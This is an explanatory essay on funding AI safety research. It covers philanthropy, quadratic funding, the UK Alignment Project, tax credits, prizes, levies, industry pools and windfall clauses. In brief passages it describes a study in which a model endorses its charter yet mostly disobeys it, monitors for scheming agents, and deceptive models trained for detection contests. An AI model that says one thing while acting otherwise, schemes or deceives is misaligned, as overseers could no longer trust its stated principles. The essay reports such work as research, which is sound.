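Anthropic's computing bill averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, Redwood's $36 million grant would cover less than 18 hours of computing, and the $130 million that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising for AI resilience would cover about two and a half days.

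The comparison is a little unfair, because much of Anthropic's computing serves customers or trains new models, and safety researchers often need to do neither. Interpretability researchers can learn a good deal from small open models, and others can test a company's model over the internet for a few thousand dollars. Grants fall short when a researcher needs to retrain a frontier model, examine its internals, or repeat an experiment at several sizes to see whether a method still works on larger models. Permission is also an obstacle in these cases, because a grant doesn't give researchers access to weights that a company won't share.

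In a job advertisement, the OpenAI Foundation sought someone to buy or rent computing across its portfolio and to manage a partnership with OpenAI for access to models and computing. The partnership could give independent researchers far more than cash would, but it would also leave them relying on one company's goodwill. A researcher who will need OpenAI's computing next year may hesitate to embarrass the company now. For that reason, computing that the foundation rents elsewhere would be more valuable, even if it cost more.

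Private donors also have no public mandate. They decide which dangers deserve study, and those decisions shape what regulators later know how to test for. The public pays part of the cost, because donors in the United States can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. The political theorist Rob Reich has argued that foundations exercise power without answering to anyone, but that they may still benefit a democracy if they try out long-term ideas that elected governments neglect. On that view, a foundation is most useful when it tests an idea and then hands it to a public body. Several philanthropies help fund the British government's Alignment Project, a programme for which ministers can be held to account.

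### Paying for results

A funder who pays in advance has to guess which projects will work. In retroactive funding, the funder waits and pays for work that has already proved useful. Researchers still need money in the meantime, so some proposals add impact certificates, which are shares in the credit for a project. Investors buy the certificates early, the researchers spend the money, and a charitable funder later buys the certificates of the projects that succeeded. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried a small version in 2015, buying certificates for finished work.

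If a project costs $100,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a useful testing method, an investor breaks even only if the funder will pay $1 million for a success. The funder spends nothing on failures, and investors have a financial reason to assess each project carefully. But they will invest only if they trust that the funder will still be able and willing to pay, and FTX's collapse showed that they can't take this for granted.

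A more serious objection is that impact markets may fund harmful research. A project might have a one in ten chance of producing $2 million of public benefit and a nine in ten chance of doing $1 million of damage, perhaps by publishing a method that mainly helps attackers. On average it would do $700,000 of net harm. Investors might still back it, because they share in the payment if it goes well and lose only their stake if it goes badly. An ordinary grant-maker can refuse such a project at the start. An impact market would need someone with the same power, who would have to make most of the difficult judgements the market was meant to replace.

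Quadratic funding lets many small donors steer a large donor's money. In 2018 the economist Glen Weyl, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and the economist Zoë Hitzig proposed that each project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

G = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here c₁ to cₙ are the individual donations and G is the total that the project receives. A matching fund pays the difference. Consider three projects, each of which raises $100:

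| Project | Donations | Total under the formula | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a shared set of tests | 25 people give $4 | (25 × 2)² = $2,500 | $2,400 |
| A new interpretability tool | 4 people give $25 | (4 × 5)² = $400 | $300 |
| One laboratory's private software | 1 person gives $100 | 10² = $100 | $0 |

The formula favours projects with many supporters, because wide support is a sign that a project is a public good. If the matching fund held only $900, the organisers would scale every match down to a third, giving the tests $800 and the tool $100.

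The square roots in the rule lead developers to fund the efficient amount of research. In the earlier example, five developers each gain 4 ln G from a shared pool of research, G. Under this rule, a developer that adds a small amount to its donation, c, raises the pool by √G/√c times as much. It keeps giving until its own marginal benefit, 4/G, equals √c/√G. Summed over all five developers, the right-hand side equals 1, because the square roots of their donations add up to √G. Their combined marginal benefit therefore equals the cost of a unit, which is the Samuelson condition, and the pool reaches 20 units. Each developer gives 0.8, so together they pay for the same 4 units they would have bought without the scheme, and the matching fund pays for the other 16.

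The formula helps decide where money should go, but somebody still has to provide most of it. To reach 50 units, the level that also counts the public's benefit, millions of people would each have to give a tiny fraction of a cent, and nobody would bother. Ordinary people also can't easily judge an alignment proposal, so in practice the votes would come from researchers, who would be voting partly on their friends' work.

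Cheating is also easy. The person who gave $100 to the private software could open 25 accounts, give $4 from each and collect a $2,400 match. Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding for open-source software since 2019, has had to put substantial resources into checking that donors are real and separate people.

Trials of impact certificates and quadratic funding in areas close to AI safety have been small. In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander and Manifund ran a $20,000 round of impact certificates for forecasting projects. In 2024 Manifund distributed about $200,000 through a form of quadratic funding among projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that supplies many of the field's donors. Participants received some of the money to give away, so they didn't need a reason to donate their own, but their choices also cost them little. Nobody appears to have published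 a comparison of either method with ordinary grants for AI safety research, so the case for them still rests mostly on theory.

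## How could governments pay for safety research?

A government can fund a public good through taxes, so it doesn't have to persuade people to contribute or rely on a few donors whose wealth rises and falls with AI shares. It can pay researchers for their time, refund part of the cost of whatever research companies choose to do, or pay only for results. The choice affects who decides which research gets done.

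| Instrument | What the government pays for | Who chooses the research |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A researcher's costs, whatever the result | Officials and expert reviewers |
| Public laboratory | Staff and equipment | The laboratory's managers, within a remit from ministers |
| Free computing | Time on a public supercomputer | Applicants propose, and a committee allocates |
| R&D tax credit | A share of a company's research costs | The company |
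| Prize | A result that passes a test announced in advance | The government sets the goal and entrants choose the route |
| Advance purchase commitment | Copies or use of a finished product | The government sets the specification and suppliers choose the route |
| Levy | Nothing by itself, since it only raises money | Whoever spends the proceeds |

### Grants, laboratories and free computing

Grants suit research whose results nobody can describe in advance, which includes much of alignment. The funder has to choose projects beforehand and loses its money if it chooses badly, so public grants usually carry conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers £50,000 to £200,000 a project through its Challenge Fund. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals should offer research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". AISI normally pays monthly, after the researcher has reported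 on agreed milestones. A non-profit with a £200,000 grant spread over ten months would have to cover about £20,000 for the first month's work before AISI paid anything. Universities can easily do that, but a new research group may not be able to.

A government can employ safety researchers directly in a public laboratory. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to leading models, which an academic with a grant usually lacks. A public laboratory can also keep a team together for years, and it doesn't need repeat business from the companies whose models it tests. But its agenda follows the government's. Britain changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The United States also removed "safety" from its institute's name that year.

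Governments can give researchers free computing, the expense that grants cover worst. Britain's public AI supercomputers offer researchers between 10,000 and 1.4 million hours on a GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip that trains most AI models), according to techUK's *UK Government launches 'AI for Science Strategy'* (2025). At an illustrative $2 an hour, the largest allocation would be worth $2.8 million, or about what Anthropic spent on computing every 80 minutes in the first half of 2026. The scheme is open to science in general, including drug discovery and fusion energy, so safety researchers have to compete with other scientists for the time.

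### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. AISI wanted research on how to design AI systems that don't try to do dangerous things, and how to stop them if they do try. Researchers anywhere in the world had six weeks to apply.

UK AISI received more than 800 grant applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. Its staff then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 AISI announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, or about one in 13 applications.

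By then the fund had grown to over £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Some recipients also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial models, and an AISI researcher to discuss their work with.

The backers of AISI's grant programme include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, several philanthropic funds, and companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence selection and only increases the number of vetted projects that AISI can fund. At the average grant size, OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 projects, and all the money that arrived after the launch would cover about 27. If AISI kept the same standards as the budget grew, it had more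 good proposals than its original budget could fund.

In one funded project, LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system with one component that proposes hypotheses and another that checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. In another project, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what rules and incentives should govern AI systems after release, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

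Bengio is also on the project's advisory board, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published by DSIT, the British science ministry to which AISI belongs. Other members include the head of Redwood Research, a Google DeepMind scientist, and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. AISI says the reviewers and the moderation board assessed the proposals, and nothing suggests that any adviser favoured his own organisation. Still, the experts, applicants and funders in this field often know one another, which is a difficulty for public funding as well as for philanthropy.

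DSIT said that a second round would open in summer 2026, and UK AISI still expected this in March, according to its *Our priority research areas*. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though AISI expected to run other academic grants. More than 700 unsuccessful applicants therefore had no second round to enter. One round can pay for a project, but a university is unlikely to create a permanent post, or a student to choose a doctorate, based on a fund that may not return.

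### An early result

Some grant recipients have begun to publish. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which Coefficient Giving also helped fund, tests a technique that several research groups have recently promoted. In alignment midtraining, developers take a model that has learned from general text and train it on many documents describing how it ought to behave, before teaching it to act as an assistant. They hope the principles will carry over to situations that the later training doesn't cover.

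Baines and colleagues invented a world in which the model chooses which ship to send on a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. After midtraining, each model saw 8,192 worked examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. The researchers then tested it on cases where the motives conflict.

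A model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter in 90 per cent of these cases. When the researchers repeated the process with 164 of the worked examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the share fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the two versions of the model discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate, so asking the model about its principles would not have revealed the difference.

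They also tested a charter of seven rules, two of which they left out of the worked examples. The largest model followed those two rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model trained on unrelated documents. Midtraining helped, but not enough to be reliable.

A negative result like this is useful to any developer considering the technique but earns little for whoever finds it, so it is a sensible thing for a government to buy. However, Baines and colleagues worked with open models and reconstructed the method from public information, and they warn that frontier developers may do it differently. If so, a company could dismiss the finding without showing why. One paper is also little evidence of the value of the other projects, which have been running for less than a year.

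### Safeguarded AI and the October budget

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds risky research for the British government. It gives each programme director a budget and wide freedom to pursue one idea. Its Safeguarded AI programme, worth £59 million, aims to build a "gatekeeper" for AI systems in settings such as electricity grids. Experts would write a mathematical model of the grid and a list of things that must never happen. An AI system would propose a plan along with a proof that, in the model, the plan avoids them all, and a simple program would check the proof. The proof holds for the real grid only to the extent that the model is accurate.

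Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out how small the Alignment Project looked at its launch beside Safeguarded AI, which is still more than twice as large. ARIA concentrated its funding on one approach, while AISI divided a smaller sum among 60. Spreading the money is safer if nobody knows which approach will work, but some ideas need more than £1 million to be tested properly.

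In October 2026 the British government announced a package of about £600 million, mostly for defence against threats from AI. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, the largest part was £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. AISI received an extra £120 million. OpenAI and Anthropic offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits, like OpenAI's credits for cyber-defence, are private goods. The Budget that followed included £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to AI agents that go out of control, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

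Most of this money will protect people from AI systems without making the systems safer. AISI's share is the most likely to go to safety research as this reference defines it, but AISI also spends money on testing models before release. Britain is also funding research with no particular connection to safety. Computer Weekly's *UK lab gets funding to drive foundational AI research* reports that a new laboratory for fundamental AI research will receive up to £40 million over six years, more than the Alignment Project raised from all its backers. A vice-president of Google DeepMind chairs the panel that will assess applications.

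### Why an ordinary tax credit does not favour safety

Most rich countries give companies tax relief on research. The company chooses the project, and officials check only that it counts as research. This avoids the need for a grant committee, but the relief subsidises all research equally, whether or not it improves safety.

Suppose a developer gains 4 ln G from G units of safety research, as in the earlier example, and 100 ln K from K units of capability research, which makes its models more powerful. Each unit costs 1, so the developer buys 4 units of safety research and 100 of capability research. A tax credit of 20 per cent, the headline rate in Britain's main scheme, cuts the cost of each unit to 0.8. The developer then buys research until its marginal gains, 4/G and 100/K, both fall to 0.8, at 5 units of safety research and 125 of capability research.

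Safety and capability research have both risen by a quarter, so safety's share of the budget is unchanged. The credit costs the government 26 units, of which one funds extra safety research and 25 fund extra capability research that may create new dangers.

A credit for safety research alone would do much better in this example. At a rate of 80 per cent, the developer would buy 20 units of safety research and the government would pay 16. But a company could save 8 by labelling 10 units of capability research as safety research, and a tax inspector would have to catch the false claim.

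Blomquist and colleagues think an inspector could fairly easily separate monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms from work on capabilities, but would find it much harder to separate technical alignment, better reliability and methods for overseeing stronger systems. A credit limited to the first group would be harder to abuse, but it would leave out some of the research that companies have least reason to do.

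A company can claim an ordinary research tax credit for work that it keeps secret, so the public pays part of the cost and other developers get nothing. A safety credit could require publication, as the AI Futures Project proposes for its computing quota. This would also discourage companies from relabelling other work as safety research. Universities and charities would still gain little from a credit designed for companies that pay tax on their profits.

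### When a prize works better than a grant

In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. Judges could test any method by sailing to a port whose position they knew. Many experts expected the answer to come from astronomy, but the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with a very accurate timekeeper.

A prize works better than a grant when a funder can check whether someone has reached the goal but doesn't know which route will get there. A grant committee has to guess the route, and its members tend to favour the methods they know. With a prize, people who think they have a good method risk their own money, but this excludes those with no money to risk. John Harrison, who competed for Britain's longitude prize, needed advances from its administrators to continue his work, and then spent years arguing with them about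 whether he had met the conditions.

Some goals in AI safety would suit prizes. A government could offer £10 million for a published safeguard that blocks at least 99 per cent of attempts by a hired team to get weapons advice from a model, refuses no more than one harmless request in a thousand, and adds at most 1 per cent to running costs. Anthropic's classifiers add about 5 per cent for some of its models, so there is room for improvement. The organisers would need new attackers for each entry, because a safeguard that stops last year's tricks may fail against new ones.

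The rules for a prize for detecting deception are much harder to write. The organisers would need models they know are deceptive, so they would probably have to train some to lie. An entrant's detector might learn to recognise the traces of that training and miss models that became deceptive in some other way. It might also work on today's models but fail on stronger ones, which matter most.

The midtraining experiment shows how a reasonable test can miss large differences in behaviour. If a prize had gone to the model that best described and endorsed its charter in conversation, the version that followed the charter 13 per cent of the time would have scored about as well as the one that followed it 90 per cent.

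The Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, ran a contest in 2022 on how to get a model to report the information it has learned. The center had no solution to test entries against, so its researchers judged them. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. The contest was useful for finding new people, but it worked more like a set of small grants than like the longitude prize. Britain's October package includes a £15 million prize, but it is for using AI to solve public policy problems, starting with healthcare.

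### Promising to buy

In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't yet exist, or that nobody yet makes in quantity, if it meets a specification. The best-known example began in 2009, when five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Manufacturers knew the money was available but received it only if countries ordered the vaccine. Because the vaccines were already far along in development, the promise probably did more to expand production than to encourage invention.

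Paying for the use of safety tools would cover part of the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI systems safe, which research grants do not cover. Suppose a government promised to pay £100 a year for each AI agent in public services that ran under an approved monitoring system, for up to 200,000 agents. It would spend at most £20 million a year, and nothing if the monitoring systems were too clumsy for anyone to adopt.

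Paying suppliers for each use of their software works only for tools that somebody might buy, so it would not fund theoretical research. It also means paying repeatedly for software that costs almost nothing to copy, and it gives suppliers a reason to keep their code private. A government could require a supplier to release the code once the payments reached an agreed total.

Suppliers also have to believe the promise, so a purchase commitment would have to be a contract that the next government couldn't easily cancel. AISI was able to drop its second round because it had only announced it. In November 2025 Britain made a purchase commitment of up to £100 million for AI chips from British start-ups.

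### Why countries free ride

Suppose a safety project costs £50 million and would bring the world £1 billion of benefits, which countries share in proportion to the size of their economies. Britain produces about 3 per cent of world output, so it would gain £30 million. Acting only in its own interest, it would turn the project down, though the project is worth 20 times its cost. The United States produces about a quarter of world output and would gain £250 million, so it would pay for the whole project if nobody else did. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged".

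Small countries might therefore wait for the United States to pay. But American public spending on AI safety research has been modest. Congress gave the American AI Safety Institute up to $10 million in 2024. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a government programme on interpretability, control and robustness but set no budget for it.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a country with so much to gain from safety research may hold back because it fears that if it spends money on safety, its rivals will spend theirs on military or commercial AI. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country prefers to invest in capabilities whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both invested in safety. My £1 billion example leaves this out, because it counts only the benefits of the research and not what a government thinks it loses by falling behind.

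Blomquist and colleagues note that the countries with the most capable AI are competing with one another, but they hope that advanced countries outside these rivalries might act as "safety entrepreneurs".

In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. In 2025 the European Union's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing dangerous capabilities and other risks from general-purpose models. China funds safety research through its general science funds and state-backed bodies such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, but it doesn't appear to publish a separate total. These sums cover different things over different periods, so they can't be ranked. None of the published ones is large compared with what a single frontier developer spends on computing.

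The best way to share the cost depends on how one country's work helps the others, and Blomquist and colleagues describe three patterns. In the first, contributions add up, as when many countries help to develop common tests, and each is tempted to leave the work to the rest. In the second, everyone's safety depends on the least careful country, so rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for basic monitoring in poorer ones. In the third, a single breakthrough, such as a practical way to prove that a system is safe, would benefit everyone, so it makes sense to concentrate the money, and one rich country could fund the research alone.

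Blomquist and colleagues advocate no specific policy and take no position on a joint fund. They list the choice of a funding mechanism that could overcome free riding as a question for further research, but they also summarise others' proposals. In September 2024, leading Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Venice recommended funds for independent research on AI safety and verification. The same month, a United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI, but the fund was meant to narrow the gap between countries with and without access to the technology.

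Calling AI safety a global public good could create problems. Companies that expect to have to share their findings might do less research, and the few countries and companies that create most of the danger might find it easier to avoid responsibility. Developing countries might suspect that rich ones want them to pay for a problem they didn't cause. Climate negotiators dealt with a similar complaint by agreeing that all countries share the responsibility, but not equally. Under that principle, the United States and China would contribute the most to a safety fund, but their rivalry makes cooperation difficult.

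The Alignment Project is a modest version of a joint fund, and it partly avoids the question of which country pays for whose research. Canada's contribution supports four Canadian researchers, two of them at Amii, an AI institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026). Canadian taxpayers can see what their money funds, and everyone else can read the results. This arrangement is easier to defend at home than a payment into a common pool, but the money doesn't always go to the best proposal.

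### Should governments tax AI chips?

Jones ends by asking whether to tax AI chips to fund safety research, but does not answer. He says that AI companies' actions have "huge externalities" and that the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, meaning that some change could make at least one person better off without making anyone worse off.

A levy, a compulsory charge on the firms in an industry, would deal with free riding directly because no developer could refuse to pay. The companies that create the risk and their customers would bear the cost. A charge on chips would be fairly easy to collect because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. A 1 per cent levy on Anthropic's computing bill alone would raise about $180 million a year at the rate it was spending in the first half of 2026, about five times the Alignment Project's £27 million.

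Britain already has a levy of this kind on gambling companies. They used to give voluntarily to research into gambling harm and to its prevention and treatment, and some gave almost nothing. Since April 2025 they have had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of what they win from customers, depending on the type of business. A fifth of the money goes to research.

The main economic objection is that a chip levy is a crude way to charge for harm. The levy on an hour of computing would be the same whether the computing helped a hospital read scans or trained a model that could design a virus, and it would also apply to safety experiments. A government could exempt small users and refund the charge on published safety research, but officials would then have to decide what counts as safety research.

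A levy meant to deter harm also needs a higher rate than one meant to raise money for research. A 1 per cent levy would hardly change how much computing a developer buys. A 20 per cent levy might, but on Anthropic's computing bill alone it would raise about $3.6 billion a year, twice the philanthropic money expected for the whole field in 2026. The field had only about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025, so it couldn't spend that much money well at short notice. The government could spend most of it on other things, but the levy would then be mainly a tax on AI rather than a way to fund research.

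Developers might also move abroad, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". A British levy would be especially easy to avoid because a company can rent computing in another country. The United States could act alone more effectively, since most frontier developers are based there, but a government that fears losing a race with China has a reason not to make computing more expensive. A levy on chip sales wouldn't cover chips already in data centres. A levy on computing use would, but companies that run their own data centres don't receive a bill that the government could tax.

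A low levy looks easier to justify than a high one. It would raise useful sums without the government having to measure the harm from each hour of computing, and at a rate of around 1 per cent, few companies would move abroad to avoid it. Companies that pay the levy will want a say in which research it funds, and if they get one, the money may go to work they would have funded themselves. Britain distributes the research share of its gambling levy through UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder, so the industry does not choose the projects.

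## Could AI companies fund shared safety research together?

Companies could also set up a common fund themselves instead of waiting for a government to tax them. Four leading developers did this in October 2023. Their fund is still tiny compared with what any one of them spends on computing. Economists have designed contracts that might raise more, and other industries have pooled much larger sums.

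### The Frontier Model Forum's fund

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its AI Safety Fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of frontier models. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the four founders, three foundations and Jaan Tallinn contributed more than $10 million. The Forum doesn't break down the total by donor, so the companies' share may be well under $10 million.

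The AI Safety Fund chose its first grantees by invitation in 2024 and asked them to work on better ways of testing frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it would pay only for research on models already in use, and it promised to make the findings public. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, ran the fund and made the awards.

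For its next round, the fund invited applications on subjects including cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, with a deadline in January 2025. That December, the Frontier Model Forum announced 11 winners, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared just over $5 million. The success rate of about one in ten was slightly higher than in Britain's Alignment Project. One winner, Apollo Research, is building monitors that look for scheming in an AI agent's visible behaviour, without access to its internals. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

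Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has run the fund directly since then. The Forum's members are the AI developers, so their own organisation now chooses which research into their products to fund. Nothing suggests that the companies have interfered, and the fund has supported work that could reflect badly on them, such as a monitor for scheming agents. But outsiders had more reason to trust the choices under the original arrangement. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which suggests that the fund is running down.

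The fund's initial $10 million would have covered Anthropic's computing bill for about five hours in the first half of 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together pledged 50 times as much to an American government science programme that is not about safety. OpenAI pledged $200 million and the other two $150 million each, according to MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission*. However, the pledges consist of AI tools and computing rather than cash, and they go to federal agencies that may later become paying customers.

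### Grants from a single company

Developers also fund outside researchers through their own programmes. In 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million in grants for alignment research, about as much as the joint fund raised from all its donors. OpenAI's newer Safety Fellowship gives outside researchers a stipend, computing power and mentors for a few months to work on priorities that OpenAI sets.

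Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The credits pay for Tinker, its service for retraining such models. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists directions that the company finds promising, including building safeguards that survive when somebody retrains a model to remove them and estimating the worst that a motivated attacker could do with a model after its release. The company had just released two open-weight models, so research on the second topic could produce results unfavourable to the company.

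Anyone who releases open-weight models could use these findings, so the research may well be a public good. But the company still chooses which public good to pay for. Credits for a retraining service don't help theorists or researchers who study how people use finished products. The grants also introduce researchers to Tinker, and $50,000 of credits presumably costs the company less than $50,000.

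### Why the pool stays small

A shared fund encourages free riding, and it also spreads the credit for each gift among all its donors. If OpenAI runs its own fellowship, the fellows, the press and potential recruits associate the work with OpenAI, whereas few people could name the donors to the AI Safety Fund. A company that wants a reputation for safety will therefore gain more from running its own programme than from giving the same amount to a shared fund.

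A developer may also prefer to hire its own researchers, who can study its unreleased models and keep the results private. These motives don't rule out joint giving, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all backed Britain's Alignment Project. But a gift to a government programme earns goodwill from a government, which a gift to a trade body does not.

### Contracts that depend on what others pay

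An assurance contract lets each company promise to pay only if enough others do. Suppose a shared set of tests would cost $10 million and be worth $4 million to each of five developers, so none would buy it alone. Under an assurance contract, each promises $2 million, and the organiser collects the money only if all five sign. No company risks paying for a project that never happens, and if all five sign, each has a net gain of $2 million.

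This removes the risk of wasting money, but developers could still waste time. A developer that expects another to refuse has no reason to spend weeks of its lawyers' time on a contract that will lapse. If all five expect a refusal, none will sign, and the contract will lapse as they expected.

The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a remedy in 1998, which he called a dominant assurance contract. The organiser promises a bonus to everyone who signed if the project fails to reach its target. With a bonus of $500,000, each developer faces these gains:

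| | The other four all sign | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs an ordinary assurance contract | $2 million | Nothing |
| Signs Tabarrok's contract | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Refuses | Nothing | Nothing |

Under Tabarrok's contract, each developer does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. All five therefore sign, the project goes ahead and the organiser never pays a bonus. The organiser could charge each developer $2.1 million and keep $500,000 as profit.

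The contract works this well only because the project is cancelled unless all five developers sign. Suppose one refuses. The other four could still buy the tests for $2.5 million each and come out $1.5 million ahead, so they would be tempted to do so. If a developer foresees this, it will refuse to sign and get the tests for free. To prevent this, the organiser has to convince all five that it would cancel the project if any of them refused, even though the project is worth twice its cost.

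The organiser also has to know roughly how much each company values the project. If one developer values the tests at only $1 million, it won't want to pay $2 million, and the organiser may owe bonuses to the other four. Charging companies in proportion to their size would help, but they have an incentive to understate how much they value the project.

Even under a perfect contract, developers would have no reason to pay for the benefit to the public. If the tests cost $30 million and were worth $4 million to each of the five developers and $100 million to everyone else, the developers would pay at most $20 million in total and the project would fail. A government could join the contract and promise $15 million on condition that each developer paid $3 million.

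A simpler kind of public matching adds a fixed amount to each dollar that companies give. In the earlier example, where five developers each gain 4 ln G from a pool of G units of research, they together supply 4 units without a match. A one-to-one match doubles the research each company dollar funds, so the pool grows to 8 units, 4 of them from the government. A four-to-one match raises the pool to 20 units, 16 of them from the government. The companies give 4 units in every case because the public money lowers the value of further research, which offsets the match. With a different benefit curve they might give more, but a match can enlarge the pool without drawing more money from the companies.

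Companies could also vote to tax themselves. In 1993 the economist Paul Romer proposed that an industry should be able to petition the government for a levy on all its members. If enough firms voted for it, all of them would have to pay, but each could choose which of several competing research boards received its money. A firm that favours the research can vote for the levy knowing that its rivals will pay too. In a similar scheme, American cattle farmers voted in 1988 to keep a compulsory charge of $1 an animal, which pays for promotion and research. A fair vote is harder to arrange among five or six AI developers, because three or four of them could impose costs on the rest and on any newcomer.

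### Pledging future profits

A company may find it easier to promise future profits than to give money now. Under a windfall clause, developers commit to donating a large share of any extremely large profits from advanced AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly as a way to share the gains. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found that such a clause could also make a race between developers safer.

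They started from an earlier model of a race by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Each company has some level of capability and gives up part of its speed to be safe. The fastest company wins the race, and the winner's level of safety, s, is the chance that the world avoids a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. The model also includes enmity, e, which measures how bad it is for a company if a rival wins, on a scale where 0 is no loss and 1 is as bad as a disaster. If all the companies know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ, the winner's safety is

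s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a large advantage can afford to be careful. Lower enmity also makes the race safer, because a runner-up that doesn't mind losing so much has less reason to cut corners, and the leader then has less to fear from it.

A windfall clause lowers enmity because the loser knows that much of the prize will go to good causes instead of to its rival. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. The winner's safety is then 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent. Now suppose that every company pledges three-quarters of the prize, and that companies consider a donation to good causes 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. Under Bova and colleagues' formula, effective enmity falls to about 0.29 and safety rises to 0.7.

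| | No pledge | Three-quarters pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 25% | 70% |
| Leader's expected gain | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Runner-up's expected gain | 0.05 | 0.35 |

A gain of 1 means winning safely and keeping the whole prize. Both companies do better with the pledge, even though the leader gives away most of its winnings. Bova and colleagues found that companies have the most reason to join when the race is most dangerous. To get every company to join, they use an assurance contract, under which the pledge takes effect only once all competitors have signed.

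The difficulty is making the winner pay, because a company that had earned a windfall from transformative AI might be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to enforce the pledge. Bova and colleagues modelled a milder problem, whether companies would want to back out once they learned who was ahead, and found that they rarely would. But their model assumes that a disaster hurts every company equally and that no company can win without risking one.

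The clause also pays out too late to fund safety research, because the money comes after the breakthrough and the researchers working to make it safe need salaries beforehand. Its main benefit would come from weakening the race, so it could accompany a research fund but not replace one.

### SEMATECH and EPRI

American industries have twice pooled research on a much larger scale than AI developers have. In 1987, when Japanese chipmakers were overtaking American ones, 14 companies that together made about four-fifths of the United States' semiconductors set up a research consortium called SEMATECH. The Defense Department gave it about $100 million a year until 1996, and the members roughly matched that. Each member paid 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year.

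SEMATECH's members had planned to develop manufacturing processes together but were reluctant to show one another their best methods. The consortium turned instead to the suppliers that sold equipment to all of them. It paid for better machines, tested them and helped set common specifications. Micron and LSI Logic left in 1992, partly because they disliked this change. Smaller chipmakers complained from the start that the dues were too high for them and that the government was subsidising their larger competitors.

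American chipmakers regained their lead in the early 1990s. SEMATECH may have helped, but Japan's economy had also slumped, and American companies had moved into microprocessors, where they were strong. In 1996 the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members with other American chipmakers and estimated that SEMATECH had reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year, or about 9 per cent. They thought this was most likely because members had stopped duplicating one another's work. Cutting duplication makes research more efficient, but the result is disappointing if the aim is more research.

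The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) began in 1972. A 1965 blackout across the north-eastern United States had made politicians doubt that power companies did enough research, and senators proposed a federal agency that would fund research with a tax on electricity. The power companies set up their own institute first. Members paid in proportion to their size, and state regulators generally let them recover the cost from customers. Executives of member companies ran the board, and an advisory council included state regulators and other outsiders.

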